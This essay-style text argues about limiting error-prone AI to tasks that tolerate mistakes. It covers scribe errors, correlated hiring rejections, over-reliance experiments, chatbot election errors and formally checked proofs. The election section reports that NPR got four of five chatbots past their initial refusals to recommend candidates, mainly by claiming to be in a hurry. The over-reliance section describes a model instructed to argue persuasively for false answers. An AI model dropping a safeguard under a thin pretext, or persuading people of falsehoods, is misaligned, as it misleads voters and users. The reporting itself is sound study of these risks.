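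Physicians objected that the audit ignored their own review of the notes, according to JMIR, a medical journal publisher. One, Henry Li, pointed out that the tests dated from 2024. Both points are fair, and newer systems can do better. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions*, a scribe that also used video got 2% of 2,160 details wrong in simulated medication histories, though one error recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

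However, review can miss errors that were already in what the doctor heard. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes wrote notes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes and the other carried 12. Ten of the 20 misreported the patient's words, and one scribe copied eight of these while the other copied all ten. Doctors who check such a note from memory will find nothing wrong, because they heard the same mistaken words. A doctor writing by hand would probably copy the mistakes too, so this limit on review isn't unique to AI.

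Even a correct error rate can mislead whoever approves the task. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. Of those sentences, 1.47% contained invented information, and 44% of the inventions were significant, so about one sentence in 155 contained a significant invention. If significant inventions occurred independently, a 30-sentence note would have an 18% chance of containing at least one.

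Defenders of scoping can reply that an organisation may limit later uses as well as the task itself. The housing office could mark call summaries as unchecked, delete them after 30 days, and require an officer to confirm anything that goes into a decision. This applies the idea of endorsement from approximate computing to office records. Ontario's auditor similarly recommended that the software make doctors confirm they have reviewed each note. The procurement agency agreed to examine whether this is feasible.

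Supporters of wider use add that doctors' own notes are imperfect, and that none of these error rates has a matching figure for notes written without AI. One user told JMIR that a scribe got him home to his family 30 minutes earlier. A scribe can provide that benefit even if some of its drafts contain errors. An office can judge fairly well how much error it can tolerate in output that people use once and discard, but for output it stores, it also has to decide who may rely on it later.

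### Errors that many people share

An error that is tolerable once may become intolerable when millions of people use the same model. Adding up the errors isn't enough to show this, because the gains add up too. If a thousand housing offices each use the letter sorter on a thousand letters a week, together they missort 30,000 letters and spend 3,000 hours fixing the mistakes, but they still save about 29,000 hours after those repairs.

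Sharing a model matters more for who suffers the errors. Suppose 100,000 eligible households each apply to five housing offices, and each office wrongly rejects 3% of them. That makes 15,000 wrongful rejections, however they are distributed. If the offices err independently, the chance that all five reject a given household is 0.03⁵, or about one in 41 million, so almost certainly no household is rejected by all five. If the offices use one model that always gives the same answer, they all reject the same 3,000 households. Each office's accuracy is 97% in both cases.

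Approximate numbers have a similar problem. Suppose *n* offices of equal size forecast how many emergency beds they will need, and a regional planner adds up the forecasts. Let *σ* be the typical percentage error of one forecast and *ρ* the correlation between the errors of any two offices, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The typical percentage error of the total is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

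If 100 offices each have a typical error of 4% and the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the total is typically off by only 0.4%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the total is typically off by 2.8%, and adding more offices hardly reduces that. Errors that are harmless for each office may then leave the region short of beds.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used one vendor, pymetrics, which had applicants play online games and trained models to recommend for or against them. Employers usually rejected anyone the models didn't recommend. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten.

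The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If those rejections had been independent, roughly 3% of people would have been rejected for all four positions and 0.02% for all ten. This comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but a more careful calculation by Bommasani and colleagues also found more people rejected everywhere they applied than independence would predict. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies.

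An overall average also concealed differences between racial groups. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. When the researchers examined each position separately, about one in ten fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a significant margin. Those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants who reported their race.

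The study did not test language models, and it doesn't establish which rejections were mistakes, since some people may have been unsuited to all ten jobs. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models also tend to make the same errors, so an applicant may not get independent chances even when employers buy from different vendors. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links such shared biases to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

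Defenders of shared systems can fairly reply that one repair to a shared model reaches every user, whereas nobody can correct the separate bad habits of a thousand clerks. And when Bommasani and colleagues had 495 of the vendor's models assess 939 applicants, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But a typical applicant would have to apply for 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

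The premise is weakest for decisions that shut people out of something they need, because a family looking for housing can't apply to 25 cities the way someone looking for work might send 25 applications. It is stronger for sorting letters, but repeated errors can matter there too. If the model can't read one tenant's handwriting, that tenant waits an extra day every time. The office could count missorted letters by sender and have a clerk handle mail from anyone with two or more.

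### Treating rough answers as rough

A fair estimate of a model's errors doesn't protect users who believe everything the model produces. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to discount bad advice. In the third of their four experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence. Each student then received advice on five of the questions, either in a conversation with a language model or as a one-line hint.

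For the first four questions, the AI's advice was always right for some students and always wrong for others. Some students learned the correct answer after each question, while the rest received no feedback. On the fifth question, the AI always recommended the wrong answer to a question that the student had got right, with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

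| Form of advice | Feedback | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who got feedback learned to distrust an AI that kept misleading them. Without feedback, they followed that AI about as often as one that had always been right, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The figures were higher in an earlier experiment without feedback, on questions where students felt unsure. An AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of them, and one that had been right persuaded 90%. People usually consult a chatbot about things they don't know, so the earlier experiment's result may be closer to ordinary use.

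The experiments exaggerate the danger of persuasive wrong answers, because the researchers told the model to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as possible, even if it was false. An ordinary assistant that makes an honest mistake may argue less skilfully. The students also had little at stake. But the instructions warned them that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically, much like the disclaimer under a commercial chatbot.

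More prominent warnings may not do much better. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged doubtful answers as they appeared. After two weeks, nearly all were more aware of the risks, but they didn't necessarily act differently. Explanations can even make things worse. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that extracts data from documents and found that people who saw explanations written by a language model were less likely to notice its errors.

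Sources help, but they also make some errors more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its citations. In 48 cases the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the AI in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but the gap is very large, which is a warning for any service that relies on links as its main safeguard.

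The same experiment also provides the best reply. The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI helped them correct 110 wrong answers and led them to abandon 23 right ones, and only one of the 46 physicians did worse with it than without. Someone who wants wider deployment can accept that over-reliance exists and argue that the benefit outweighs the harm. People can also trust AI too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that some users hesitate to accept predictions from models that are substantially more accurate than people, and that this can do as much harm as trusting them too much.

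The most useful finding for scoping is that feedback works. Staff who sort letters get it every day, because missorted letters come back. Officers who approve housing refusals almost never get it, so the office would have to create it. It could, for example, add known mistakes to the pile and tell officers afterwards which ones they missed. The form of the advice matters too, since in the third experiment conversations persuaded 42% of students and one-line hints only 17%. A sorter that gives only a label is therefore less likely to persuade a clerk to abandon a correct judgment than an assistant that argues for its answer.

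### Keeping the boundary in place

A system's scope can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the letter sorter has run for a year with few complaints, and a manager proposes using its "rent" label to choose which tenants receive a warning about arrears. The model and labels stay the same, but a wrong label now leads to a frightened tenant and an hour of apologies instead of six minutes of rework. If a correct label still saves two minutes, the success rate needed to break even rises from 75% to 97%. The year of well-sorted mail is weak evidence about the new use, even though it makes the proposal sound safe.

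Individual users extend the boundary in a similar way. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who uses ChatGPT for meal planning and job hunting. In September he spent hours going through his midterm ballot with it. He recalled that it had once refused to discuss politics, but this time it offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. His recollection alone can't establish that OpenAI changed a policy, but his case illustrates how someone can move from recipes, where a rough answer is fine, to an election in the same chat window.

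Some election questions have exact answers, such as when registration closes. In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven major chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

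Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used an interface for software developers. The nonprofit says it compared results from this interface with those from the ordinary website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. The companies had known about the problem for some time. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) reported that experts and election officials rated more than half the answers from five models inaccurate. Anthropic said then that it would soon introduce a way to provide accurate voting information, because it didn't retrain its model often enough to keep up with specific elections.

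Companies have a commercial reason to let a general assistant answer anyway. Elangovan and colleagues point out that AI developers, like other digital platforms, gain from more users and more engagement, which isn't always good for those users. A chatbot that sends people to their election office gives up some of that engagement. The limits companies did set were also fairly easy to get around. After initial refusals, NPR got four of five chatbots to list candidates to vote for, mainly by claiming to be in a hurry.

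The seven chatbots' mistakes are weaker evidence against scoping than they first seem, because the chatbots are general products that nobody had limited to tasks that tolerate error. The mistakes arguably support scoping. They also count against an organisation relying on a maker or its users to keep a general assistant within sensible limits.

There is also a case for letting chatbots answer. Several voters told NPR that they use them for minor races with little news coverage, where they might otherwise vote without knowing anything about the candidates. The test also did not compare chatbots with voters who searched on their own, some of whom would have found an outdated page too. But the case for chatbots is much stronger for comparing candidates than for finding a deadline, because checking a chatbot's answer about a deadline means opening the election office's page, which already gives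 the deadline.

A company could separate the two tasks by having the model compare candidates and ordinary software supply deadlines from official records. The housing office can protect its own boundary by requiring the director's approval for each new use of the labels, as its specification does. Someone outside the company can also tighten the boundaries if they have the power to enforce them. California withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on freeways, and Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list.

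### What the limits leave out

Even if the first four premises hold, scoping could be a poor strategy if it excludes the work that matters most. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) argues that machine learning has had only modest social and economic effects, partly because organisations can't trust it in safety-critical work, where a failure would harm people or the environment. Carchidi adds that organisations have had to rearrange their work around limits they poorly understand, which is a fair description of scoping. Carchidi proposes $1.5 billion of American research over five years into systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules and whose performance can be guaranteed.

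Defenders can answer that modest gains add up. A thousand offices would save 29,000 hours a week by sorting letters, which equals the work of more than 700 full-time staff. But a model can be valuable in some of the excluded work even when it makes mistakes. If a hospital had kept AI away from the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment because it was sometimes wrong, it would have prevented 23 errors and left 110 uncorrected. Nobody would have noticed those 110, because an organisation can investigate the mistakes its AI makes but has no record of the ones it would have prevented.

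The housing office has a similar hidden loss if it bars the model from eligibility decisions altogether. On the earlier assumptions, a 97% accurate model with a five-minute check saves about seven minutes per application. Over a thousand applications, that is 117 hours, enough to decide another 350 by hand. Without the model, some families wait longer, and that harm counts alongside the harm to families the model would wrongly refuse. However, the saving becomes a loss if officers catch only half the errors, which is quite plausible given the experiments on over-reliance.

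#### How quickly a limit goes out of date

A limit that was sensible when set may be too strict a year later. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In May 2026 Marcus guessed that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%. He may have been right about that model, but in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

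A score of 41.3% still means that most of the projects fell short. Whether that is good enough depends on how easily a client can recognise a bad result. Suppose a project takes a freelancer *H* hours, and the client needs *k* hours to judge the AI's attempt. If the attempt fails, the freelancer does the work after all. When the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the average time per project, leaving out the AI's own cost, is

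$$k + (1 - p)H.$$

For a ten-hour project and a one-hour check, the expected time is 10.75 hours at a success rate of 2.5%, so trying the AI first wastes time. At 41.3% it is 6.9 hours, a saving of almost a third. The break-even point is 10%. In thirteen months, using AI for this kind of work became worthwhile, although the AI remained unreliable at it. An organisation that excluded such projects in 2025 and never reviewed that decision would be losing money, even though the decision was correct when it was made.

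#### Exact answers with a strict checker

Scoping also goes wrong if an organisation judges tasks only by whether they tolerate approximate answers. A mathematical proof tolerates no error, yet writing one suits an unreliable model very well if the proof is in a formal language that a program can check line by line. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about how many steps certain calculations need, which had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with versions for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported.

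Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

The checker discards the failures, so they cost only computing time. But it has to be strict. If it wrongly accepts a share *f* of the bad attempts, the share of accepted attempts that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

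If *p* is 1% and the checker passes one bad attempt in a hundred, only about half of the accepted answers are correct. If it passes one bad attempt in ten thousand, 99% are correct. A human reviewer who misses half of a model's errors would be almost useless here, while a proof checker is nearly ideal. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

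Marcus expects these techniques to work best in areas like mathematics and coding, where formal checking applies directly, and to be limited elsewhere. That seems right for much office work, since no program can check, for example, whether a letter is kind. Even where a strict check is possible, it may make the model unnecessary. If the housing office could write its eligibility rules as code to check the model's decisions, it could use that code to make the decisions instead. Mathematics is different because checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

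A boundary is still necessary, as defenders of scoping argue, but advocates of wider deployment are right that it should include some exact work. The remaining question is how often to reconsider it. On the earlier figures, testing the eligibility system and the officers who check it takes about 20 hours. If passing would save 117 hours over the next thousand applications, a retest is worthwhile whenever the office thinks the chance of passing is better than about one in six.
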